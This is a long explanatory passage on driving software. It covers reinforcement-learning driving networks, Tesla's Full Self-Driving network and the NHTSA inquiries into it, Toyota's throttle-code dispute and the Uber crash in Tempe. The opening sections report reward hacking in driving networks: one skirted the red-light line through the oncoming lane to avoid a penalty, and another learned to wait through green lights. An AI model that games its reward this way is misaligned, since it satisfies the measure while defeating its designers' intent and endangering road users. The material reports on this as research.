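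A network can also earn its reward in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes smaller networks trained with a method similar to Gigaflow's on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In the simulator, a red light was a line across the lane leading into the junction, and crossing it brought a penalty. One network sometimes swung into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the junction without a penalty.

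The researchers examined 110 of this network's red-light violations in CARLA and estimated that 16 per cent were of this kind. In the other 84 per cent, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red but was not yet fully inside the junction. CARLA counts that as a violation, although the training reward did not.

As far as Sisask and colleagues know, the Apple team modelled red lights and the penalty for running them in much the same way, yet Gigaflow's network hardly ever ran a red light in CARLA. The Tartu network had about a tenth as many weights and had practised for 57 years instead of 9,500, which, unlike the penalties, may explain the difference.

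An older reward caused the opposite fault. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Roach, a well-known CARLA planner, sometimes learned to wait at green lights when it was retrained. Roach's reward gives points at every moment for driving at the right speed, which a hand-written planner calculates. At a red light the right speed is zero. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waited through the green phase soon collected full points again. In many training runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but the finished networks still slowed down as they approached green lights.

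The Apple team anticipated a related problem. Discounting discourages waiting: with γ at 0.999, a two-minute stop cuts the value of everything after it by a third. If the rest of the trip is worth 2 points, the stop reduces that by 0.66, and a driver with a red-light penalty of 0.5 gets a higher total reward by running the light. A ten-second stop reduces it by only 0.07, so the team limited red lights to ten seconds in training. In the benchmark tests the network also handled much longer ones, although under the reward formula alone, running some of them would bring a higher reward.

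Jaeger's team responded to Roach's trouble with a much simpler reward:

```
reward = route completed in this step × p₁ × p₂ × … − T
```

Each *p* is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward while the car breaks a lesser rule, such as a speed limit. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts one point (*T* = 1). A car can complete a route only once, so it gains nothing by standing still.

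The simple reward gives the network fewer hints. When each weight update averaged over 256 examples, networks trained on it scored 21 out of 100 in CARLA, while those trained on Roach's reward scored 34. With 1,024 examples per update, which makes it easier to spread training over many processors, the networks trained on the simple reward scored 38 and those trained on Roach's scored 2. On many routes the Roach-trained cars did not drive at all, because they earned points for their position and direction even while standing still. With 30 times as much practice and even more examples per update, networks trained on the simple reward scored 64. A hand-written planner scored 73, but it had advance information about the test situations that no real car would have.

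Even the simple reward needed a fix, because a nuPlan test drive always lasts 15 seconds and a car that finished its route early gained nothing more by avoiding a crash. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a small bonus for every further moment of the drive.

Unlike Gigaflow's reward, Roach's gives the car credit for matching the speed and position set by a hand-written planner, which sometimes gets them wrong. Having many reward terms is probably not the problem in itself, since Gigaflow trained well with ten terms and 256,000 examples per update.

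### Traffic made of copies

A network trained only among copies of itself may not drive well among people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that networks trained to maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives part of the reason: self-play has succeeded mostly in variants of zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and driving is probably not one. A chess program that no copy of itself can beat is likely to do well against strangers too, but in traffic a habit such as giving way to the right works only if the other drivers share it.

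In the Tartu experiments, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The side road had a line where drivers must give way. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the network changed the outcome in only one scene, so the cars had learned a way of sorting out who goes first that had almost nothing to do with the road markings. Their reward contained no penalty for ignoring the line, partly because the researchers had not found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way.

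The network stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians waiting at a crossing, although it received no reward for stopping. When a pedestrian was already walking across, the network stopped in 14 per cent of scenes, drove past behind them in 71 per cent and cut in front of them in 15 per cent.

Gigaflow's much larger network did better on a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated road users resemble recorded ones. It scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best models trained on recordings of human driving and 0.72 for the recordings themselves. That is a good result for a network trained without such recordings, although a model in which nobody moves scored 0.50.

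The high nuPlan and Waymax scores are weaker evidence of performance in human traffic than they seem. The other cars in those tests start from recorded positions but then follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a distance from the car in front. Rahmani and colleagues note that such models do not reproduce the variety of real drivers well. Gigaflow's own pedestrians were not very realistic either. *SHRED* (2026) points out that they move by the same equations as its cars, and gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate rules of motion and separate rewards.

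It is also unclear how much the copies contribute. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a network that drove only one car in mixed traffic with versions that also drove up to ten of the cars around it. The self-play versions showed no consistent advantage, even though they had twice as many training updates.

### Adding human driving back in

Waymo researchers had combined the two methods before Gigaflow. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a network on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco to maximise

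```
expected return + λ × average log-probability of the human's action
```

The reward covered only safety, penalising the system for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. The system had to learn everything else about good driving from the recordings. A number, λ, sets how much imitation counts, and the researchers chose it by trial. In situations unlike any in the recordings, the system learns mostly from the reward.

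On the most difficult 1 per cent of test scenes, the combined network crashed or left the road in 2.6 per cent of cases. The best network trained by imitation alone failed in 4.2 per cent, and one trained on the reward alone in 4.3 per cent. The reward-only network also swerved and accelerated abruptly. Over all scenes, however, the combined network was no safer than the imitation network (2.8 against 2.5 per cent), and it covered 88 per cent of the human driver's distance, compared with 97 per cent for the imitation network. A small extra reward for progress made it drive further with little loss of safety, but a large one made it less safe. The other road users in these tests replayed their recorded movements, so some of the crashes happened because a recorded car drove into the network's car, which was not where the human driver had been at that moment.

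Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, start from self-play instead. They found that self-play alone can produce "effective but alien driving conventions", and they added a term that pulls the network towards human behaviour. Thirty minutes of recorded driving were enough, about 2,500 times less than comparable imitation methods use, and training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The resulting cars coordinated with recorded human drivers who were not in their training data. However, a recording cannot react to the car, so the test does not show how human drivers would respond to it.

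Another approach starts with a finished imitation network and teaches it what to avoid. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, searched for paths that stay within 0.3 to 1 metre of the human driver's on average but are rated as complete failures by an automatic scorer. They found at least one for 86 per cent of their training scenes, so a network can copy a human to within a metre and still plan a crash. Training the network to avoid these paths raised its score on a set of difficult scenes by 4.1 per cent over the strongest comparable planner. Because the scorer's ratings define failure, a danger that the scorer misses never becomes an example to avoid.

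## Tesla's Full Self-Driving: written rules replaced by a trained network

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes a Tesla in towns and on motorways. Despite the name, a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over, both in the United States and in the dozen or so European countries that now allow FSD. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, put the number of paying customers at 1.7 million in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in Texas with nobody at the wheel.

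Until early 2024, hand-written code controlled how Teslas using Full Self-Driving drove in town. In the release notes for version 12, which Electrek reproduced in *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, Tesla wrote that a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips was "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code".

### The code that stayed

Tesla's sentence covered only the "city-streets" driving stack. Fortune (2025) reported that the cars kept their hand-written rules on motorways until the end of September 2024, so for some months they used trained weights only in town.

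Programmers also still write the software underneath. On its undated page *AI & Robotics*, Tesla lists the programs that start the computer, a customised Linux system and the code that carries sensor data to the networks. (Parts of the page describe the design before version 12, so it is an imperfect guide to the present one.)

Another part is a "degradation detection system", which is meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras. It is known mainly through an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the training data and the classification threshold of two versions of this detector. This suggests that the detector combines a trained network, which produces a score, with a threshold for that score that people can read and edit.

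Outsiders cannot check the figure of 300,000 lines, what those lines did, or whether any written rule can still override the network. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, raises the possibility that Tesla plays down the separate parts of its system for marketing reasons. Tesla had never published the old code either, so the rewrite mostly changed what its own engineers could look up.

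Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, has described the replacement in several talks. The network takes in camera video, the route, the car's speed and sound, and puts out the next steering and acceleration commands, 36 times a second. In an October 2025 post, which wallstreetcn translated in *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Elluswamy estimated the size of the input. Seven cameras take 36 pictures a second of 5 million pixels each, and the network looks back over 30 seconds. Cut into patches of 25 pixels, that makes

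```
7 × 36 × 5,000,000 × 30 / 25 ≈ 1.5 billion patches
```

Elluswamy rounds the total up to 2 billion and calls it an illustration, not the exact configuration. With so many inputs and only two outputs, the network can easily learn to rely on false clues. His own example is a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking, the same kind of mistake as braking because the dashboard brake light is on.

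### From one close pass to a new version

In one of Elluswamy's examples, a Tesla drove too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the person at the wheel intervened. Tesla turns such an incident into new weights in six steps. A step is "documented" if a regulator's file confirms it, "claimed" if only Tesla describes it, and "inferred" if it follows from other evidence.

1. Selecting clips (claimed). The fleet drives the equivalent of 500 years a day, said Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. At that rate it would take 19 days to match Gigaflow's entire training run, but Tesla cannot store it all. Software in the cars looks for clips that meet a trigger. The trigger can be a written condition, a small network that recognises one kind of scene, or a gap between what the driving network predicted and what actually happened.

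2. Shadow mode (claimed in 2019, inferred for today). A new network runs silently in customers' cars, and a program compares its choices with the driver's. Tesla's Andrej Karpathy presented the idea at the company's Autonomy Day in 2019, according to a listener's notes in kiddz's forum thread *Tesla Live Stream*. Elluswamy's comparison of prediction and outcome sounds similar, but he did not say that unreleased networks still ride along.

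3. Labelling (claimed). The driver's own steering and pedal use can serve as the right answer, as in Nvidia's network. Outputs such as road edges need separate labels. Tesla writes that its programs create them by combining sensor data over time, so that a clear view of a parked car from ten metres could label the blurred view from eighty.

4. Retraining (claimed). Tesla trains on the selected clips and also uses reinforcement learning in a simulator. When a listener asked about penalties for collisions, Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, confirmed that Tesla uses them and said that explicit collision checks can supply them. A few lines of readable code may therefore shape the weights without ever running in the car. How much of the driving comes from imitation and how much from rewards is not public.

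5. Regression tests (documented, but without results). A regression is a behaviour that worked before an update and fails after it. Tesla replays old incidents with the new network to look for them. NHTSA noted that the word "regressions" appears frequently as a metric in Tesla's internal documents and asked how the company defines it.

6. Staged release (inferred). New versions reach some cars before others, and Fortune reported that development had split, so not every Tesla could get the latest performance. Tesla has not published what a version must achieve before it goes to more cars.

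If the driver brakes and the network running in shadow mode would have kept going, the clip is worth reviewing, but the disagreement does not show which of the two was right. Shadow mode is also an open-loop test, and Elluswamy warned that good open-loop results may not carry over to the road.

For closed-loop tests, Tesla trained a second network to generate the video from all eight cameras in response to each steering and pedal command. In the replay of the dog walker, the newer driving network steered the car away from the pedestrian earlier. A stop sign from the original scene was missing in the replay, but Elluswamy told the audience that this was not the important detail. That is reasonable when the test is about how much room the car gives a pedestrian, though the missing sign would matter a great deal in a test of whether the car stops.

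### Why fixing one behaviour can change another

Suppose programmers want a car to leave 1.5 metres beside a pedestrian instead of 1.0. In hand-written code they change one number:

```
if pedestrian: gap = 1.5    # was 1.0
if post:       gap = 0.6
```

The second line stays the same. Rules can still interact. For example, the wider gap might take the car over the centre line, and another rule might then make it brake. But a programmer can search the code for every place that uses the gap.

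Now let a tiny network calculate the gap from two inputs:

```
gap = w1*upright + w2*moving
```

A walking pedestrian is upright and moving (1, 1), and a post is only upright (1, 0). With weights of 0.6 for upright and 0.4 for moving, the car leaves 1.0 metre beside the pedestrian and 0.6 beside the post. Engineers then train the car on the pedestrian alone until it leaves 1.5 metres. Both weights affected the error equally, so both rise by 0.25, to 0.85 and 0.65. The car now leaves 1.5 metres beside the pedestrian, but it also leaves 0.85 beside the post. In a street with only 0.7 metres to spare beside the post, the car could pass before the training but now has to cross the centre line or stop.

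In general, correcting scene A changes the output in scene B by

```
change in B = change in A × (xA · xB) / (xA · xA)
```

where *x* stands for the inputs of each scene and the dot for multiplying them pair by pair and adding up. Here that is 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. For small training steps the formula also holds in a deep network, if *x* stands for how strongly each weight affects the output in that scene. The overlap between two scenes is then a sum over millions of weights, and nobody can estimate it by reading them. The same overlap is the reason training works at all, because a correction for one dog walker carries over to others.

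Engineers can protect the post by adding it to the training data. Weights of 0.6 and 0.9 give the right gap for both. In a June 2026 talk, also called *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy argued that a network with enough capacity, trained on all the data at once, avoids a "whack-a-mole problem" in which each fix breaks something else. The PlanTF experiments partly support this, since planners lost far fewer passes when engineers mixed older examples into the retraining. But retraining this way protects only what is in the data, and Elluswamy added that Tesla needs good tests to catch other failures before release.

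According to NHTSA's files, at least one FSD release made the cars behave worse. In autumn 2021 Tesla recalled about 11,700 cars (recall 21V-846) because version 10.3 of FSD Beta had introduced false collision warnings and needless emergency braking. The cause was a communication fault in the software, so the case is not evidence that correcting one behaviour spoiled another through shared weights. NHTSA's July 2026 request could produce such evidence. The agency asked for the definition of "regressions", performance comparisons between versions, and any trade-offs from updates meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility. For example, raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more real fog. Fortune cited volunteers' records in which the average distance between critical interventions in city driving had risen from 21 miles to 40, but such an average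 can improve while some behaviours get worse.

### One network or several parts

Tesla used to build its driving software from separate parts because, as Elluswamy said in 2025, this was "so much easier to debug". He said Tesla gave up this approach mainly because nobody could write down what people want from a driver. In one of his videos, a large puddle covers the lane, and the car briefly uses the oncoming lane to avoid it. A programmer could write a rule against puddles and another against oncoming lanes, but the right choice also depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the car can see. Even if each of these four conditions is a simple yes or no, the programmer has 16 cases to cover. Elluswamy called such choices "mini-trolley problems" on the social network X (quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*) and argued that a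 network can learn them from human driving.

He also argues that separating perception from planning loses information. In another pair of videos, the car waited for chickens to cross a road but drove around geese that were standing on one. A perception module that reports only "bird, stationary" gives the planner no way to tell the two situations apart, and Elluswamy did not want to write a "chicken leg detector". A third advantage is that a single network takes a predictable time to produce each command.

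These examples show that the network can make such judgements, but Tesla chose the videos and did not say how often the network misjudges similar scenes. Elluswamy's claim that driving with FSD is twice as safe as driving manually is based on company figures that critics dispute.

For debugging, Tesla has the network produce other outputs besides the two commands, such as nearby vehicles, traffic lights, road edges, a 3D model of the scene or an explanation in words. If a car parks too close to another car, engineers can check whether the 3D model shows the other car in the wrong place. If it does, the network misjudged the geometry, and they can correct that in training. The 3D model takes about 220 milliseconds to generate, during which the car issues about eight commands. Elluswamy said engineers can detach some of these outputs in the car and use them only in training or debugging.

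He went further and said that such outputs give some guarantees about safety. That claim is too strong because, as with openpilot's lane lines, the network can draw a scene correctly and still base its steering on something else. Errors in the 3D model are useful clues to a fault, but its accuracy is little evidence of why the car steers as it does.

Waymo argues for keeping distinct parts in the driving software. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single large network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. One of Waymo's reasons is that engineers who know which objects are in a scene can test whether the part responsible for detecting them found them all, without waiting for a driving mistake. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov preferred a few large components, trained together, and said there was no consensus on whether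 a single component would be better.

Tesla's and Waymo's systems are more alike than the companies' marketing suggests. Waymo's Dolgov agrees with Tesla that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs, and the parts of Waymo's system also exchange embeddings. The remaining difference is in how engineers can trace an error, such as running a red light. If perception passes the light's colour to a planner, engineers can check whether the value was green, which means perception failed, or red, which means the planner did. Tesla's engineers can also get the colour from their network, but the steering doesn't necessarily depend on that output.

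### What US regulators are examining

The United States does not approve driver-assistance software before sale. NHTSA investigates afterwards and can require a recall. It begins with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if it finds signs of a real problem.

In October 2025 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most fall into three groups, and some reports belong to more than one:

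| Alleged behaviour with FSD on | Owners' complaints | Manufacturer's crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering or crossing into oncoming lanes | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turning lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In at least some of the red-light cases, the car apparently stopped, then drove on while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the fault might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since taken action there, but has not described it. A correction to the map is a plausible guess, because retraining shared weights is a clumsy way to change a car's behaviour at one junction.

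By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints and followed up with *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For every crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including which traffic signals the system perceived, whether it perceived them correctly, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do. It also asked what the car had shown the driver, because a person can supervise the software only if there is time to react.

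The second inquiry concerns poor visibility. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and has since relied on cameras alone. NHTSA reviewed nine crashes, one of them fatal, and reported in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that FSD had failed to recognise common conditions such as glare or had given no warning until immediately before the crash. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends.

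Tesla started work on an update to the detector in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. The agency also suspects that some crashes are missing from the count, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

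In one of the 24 items in its July request, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe the trained detector's logic. In others, it asks for the size of the training set, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, ten random samples of each condition that triggers a warning, and counts of correct and false alarms. NHTSA also wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of what cameras alone can do. It is also examining a 2024 change that required no training, in which Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

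The third case is still a petition. In *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), NHTSA recorded a claim, supported by three video links, that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools. The claim involves about 1,000 vehicles and no crashes. In October 2026 the agency opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition. Programmers could write a school-zone speed limit as a rule, but it is not public whether Tesla's cars contain such a rule.

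### What the crash records leave out

The public sees little of this material. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility inquiry were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, Land Line found in *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

Manufacturers must also report fatal crashes in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla's reports are public only in redacted form, and they often do not show whether the driver had been using FSD or Autopilot, an older and simpler system. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) could therefore name only "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot" in connection with a death in Buena Vista, New Jersey. Hill and Parkinson (2026) faced the same uncertainty in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

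Confirmation that Tesla's driver assistance was engaged does not establish what caused a crash. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey highway and killed an oncoming driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, while Tesla reported its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Both accounts may be true, since a driver can override the system. Federal investigators confirmed that the driver had done so in another fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

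In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not independently confirmed his account and that the car's data logs could show what the system was doing.

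## Toyota's throttle code and Uber's 2018 crash: what investigators could read

The cause of a crash can stay in dispute even when people wrote every line of the software. Two teams of experts read the 2005 Toyota Camry's throttle code and reached different conclusions. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 combined written rules with learned perception, and investigators worked mainly from the car's recorded data.

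### Cars that sped up on their own

With the 2002 Camry, Toyota began replacing the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a motor and software. The throttle lets air into the engine, and opening it makes the car accelerate. Many drivers reported that their Toyotas had sped up by themselves, and critics suspected the electronics. Toyota had recalled cars because floor mats could trap the pedal and some pedals stuck.

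NHTSA asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) counts 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration between 2000 and 2010, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. Complaints did not rise across all Toyota models when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle, but they did rise with publicity.

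From April to August 2010, NASA's software team examined more than 280,000 lines of code from the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. They scanned the source code for common mistakes and used a model checker, which works through every possible order of events in a simplified model of a program. They also built simulations of the throttle functions and compared them with real cars. To explain the complaints, the software would have to open the throttle with nobody pressing the pedal, keep fuel and ignition working properly and leave no fault code. The team found no path through the code that did this, and concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had described. They added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

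Toyota's throttle code looked respectable by one measure, the number of warnings from a scanning tool. In its software appendix, NASA reported 1.41 warnings per thousand lines, or 0.74 counting comments and blank lines, and wrote that a figure near or below one usually indicates a well-managed development process. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced in 2011 that sticking and trapped pedals were still the only known causes of dangerous unintended acceleration in Toyotas.

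### Barr's review of the same code

*Bookout v. Toyota*, a lawsuit over a fatal Camry crash, went to trial in Oklahoma in 2013. The plaintiffs hired Michael Barr, a specialist in the software inside machines, whose team had access to Toyota's code for about 18 months in a secure room in Maryland. In his slides for the trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr called the code's quality unreasonable and said some of its bugs could cause unintended acceleration.

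The Camry's engine computer ran 24 small programs, called tasks. One of them, which Barr called Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle, and another drove the throttle motor. If a memory error stopped Task X, the motor task would keep using the last throttle value, and pressing or releasing the accelerator would have no effect. Toyota's five fail-safe modes for throttle faults were also part of Task X, so they would stop with it.

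| Kind of defect | Barr's finding | What NASA reported or Toyota told NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Stack overflow (temporary data spilling into other memory) | The worst case fills 94% of the 4,096 bytes available, before counting functions that call themselves | Toyota gave a figure of 41% |
| Unprotected variables | The target throttle angle has no backup copy | Throttle control variables have multiple copies |
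| Memory chip errors | The main processor's memory has no error correction | Error correction is among the protections |
| Complexity | 67 functions score above 50 on a scale of branching that Barr used to mark code as untestable; the throttle-angle function scores over 100 | 200 functions are longer than 75 lines |
| Broken coding rules | More than 80,000 violations of MISRA C | About 7,100 violations, from a check of 35 rules |
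| Unnoticed task failures | For 15 of the 24 tasks, at least one car test showed no reaction to the failure | A watchdog timer is among the protections |

The stack figures show how much a review depends on what the manufacturer discloses. Toyota's figure of 41 per cent stack use would leave about 2,400 bytes free, but 94 per cent would leave only about 250. Barr said Toyota's calculation had left out some 350 functions and the operating system's own use of the stack. NASA also never received the code for the monitor chip that checks the main processor. Toyota had no copy either, because a supplier had written it.

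In one test with the cruise control set to 68 mph (109 km/h), the Camry passed 90 mph (145 km/h) after Task X stopped, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. If the driver was already touching the brake when the task stopped, the monitor chip acted only after the driver fully released the pedal.

### What stayed in dispute

The car tests show what happens after Task X stops, but not how often it stops on the road or whether it did so in this crash. Barr acknowledged that it was impossible to identify the specific defect with certainty, and put the failure of Task X at more likely than not. The argument was partly one of elimination. Inspectors had found no mechanical fault, and photographs showed no sign of a trapped pedal. There were also 150 feet (46 metres) of skid marks, which Koopman (2014), the plaintiffs' other software expert, took as a sign that the throttle was open while the driver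 braked. (This is the same Philip Koopman who gave the example of the orange safety shirts.)

The car held no record that could settle the question, because Toyota's software logged no error and the engine would run normally again after a restart. NASA had already noted that the main processor could restart in 94 milliseconds, too fast for a driver to notice, and that no recorder stored the event. Testers could not try every case either. Each of the 24 tasks can be running or stopped, which gives 2²⁴, or almost 16.8 million, combinations before counting speeds, pedal positions and drivers' reactions.

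The software engineer David Cummings, whose company has worked for several carmakers, challenged three of the plaintiffs' arguments in *why every embedded software developer* (2017): the number of global variables (values that any part of the program can change), the number of MISRA C violations, and an estimate that such an incident should happen somewhere in Toyota's fleet every week or two. He also objected that one of the two experts had criticised the code without seeing it.

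NASA's data give some reason to doubt the totals. Three rules on macros, a kind of text shortcut in C, account for nearly 99 per cent of the violations in its check, and most of those have little obvious connection with a stuck throttle. Barr's count of more than 11,000 global variables matches NASA's figures only if it includes 1,980 variables that can each be used in just one file. Toyota's software also had no backup of the throttle angle and ran all five fail-safes in one task. These flaws are more serious, and they do not depend on how rule violations are counted.

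The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million, according to a Safety Research & Strategies article reproduced in Mecrisp-Stellaris Folkdoc's *Critical Systems*. Toyota settled hours later, before the jury could set punitive damages. The verdict assigned responsibility but did not establish which defect, if any, had opened the throttle. NHTSA and NASA had reached the opposite conclusion, but Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how.

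### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with speeds converted from miles per hour.

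| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Herzberg's classification | Predicted path and the car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
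| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around her; braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | The operator takes the wheel |

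Before the impact, the car had begun slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

### How a new label erased her path

The software predicted where an object would go from its recent positions and from a typical goal for its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally follow the lane. When the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. In code, such a rule can be very short (this is an illustration, not Uber's program):

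```
if new_class != old_class:
    history = []
```

While the history was empty, the software had no record of Herzberg's movement. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever a label lasted long enough for a new history to begin, the software assumed she would travel along the lane as a vehicle or bicycle would.

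Herzberg's actual path was simple. She had just entered the lane to the car's left 3.9 seconds before impact, and 2.4 seconds later she was partly in the car's lane. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have covered about 3.4 metres in that time, roughly the width of a lane. Software that had kept a record of her positions could have projected her path and predicted the collision while there was still time to brake.

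Another gap in the rules was that the software could assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians near a crossing, but assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It could still use their speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

### One second without braking

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed it to respond in stages:

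1. For one second the car held back its planned braking, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning.
2. If braking within the limits could then still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If not, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. It did not brake hard merely to reduce the force of the impact.

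Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the suppression began. It was travelling at 19.3 metres per second, and stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres even if the car reaches that deceleration at once. The software therefore could not have stopped the car in time within its own limits.

Removing the delay alone would have changed little. With braking limited to increasing at 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its 7 m/s² maximum, and Herzberg was 1.2 seconds away. If the car had started braking immediately under both limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h instead of 63. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on changes in braking to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at about 37 km/h. These estimates leave out any lag in the brakes, but they require only the car's speed, its distance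 from Herzberg and the written limits, so an engineer could have done a similar calculation before the crash.

### Which causes were readable

A reader of the specification or the code could have found the missing goal for pedestrians away from crossings, the deleted history and the suppressed braking. The first was also foreseeable because Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they regularly met people crossing the road away from crossings, and Uber trained them for this.

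Investigators could also read that Uber had chosen to switch off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system drove. It did so because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors. But a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

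Investigators found in the logs that the software had classified Herzberg as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. They did not explain why, beyond remarking that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The NTSB does not describe the classifier's internal design, but it writes that the development of such driving systems relies on machine learning, and a trained network is by far the most likely source of labels like these.

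The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber relied on the operator to make up for the software's faults, and an attentive one would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

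### What investigators need from a learned system

Investigators need logs first, because a network's weights do not record what it did on a particular evening. Uber gave investigators data on the whole trip of about 39 minutes, including intermediate results such as the class and predicted path of detected objects. A modular stack makes such results relatively easy to record, but an end-to-end network may not produce them, or may produce labels that do not affect its steering. The logs also helped investigators check the operator's claim to have been using the car's tablet just before the crash; the tablet's data showed no interaction.

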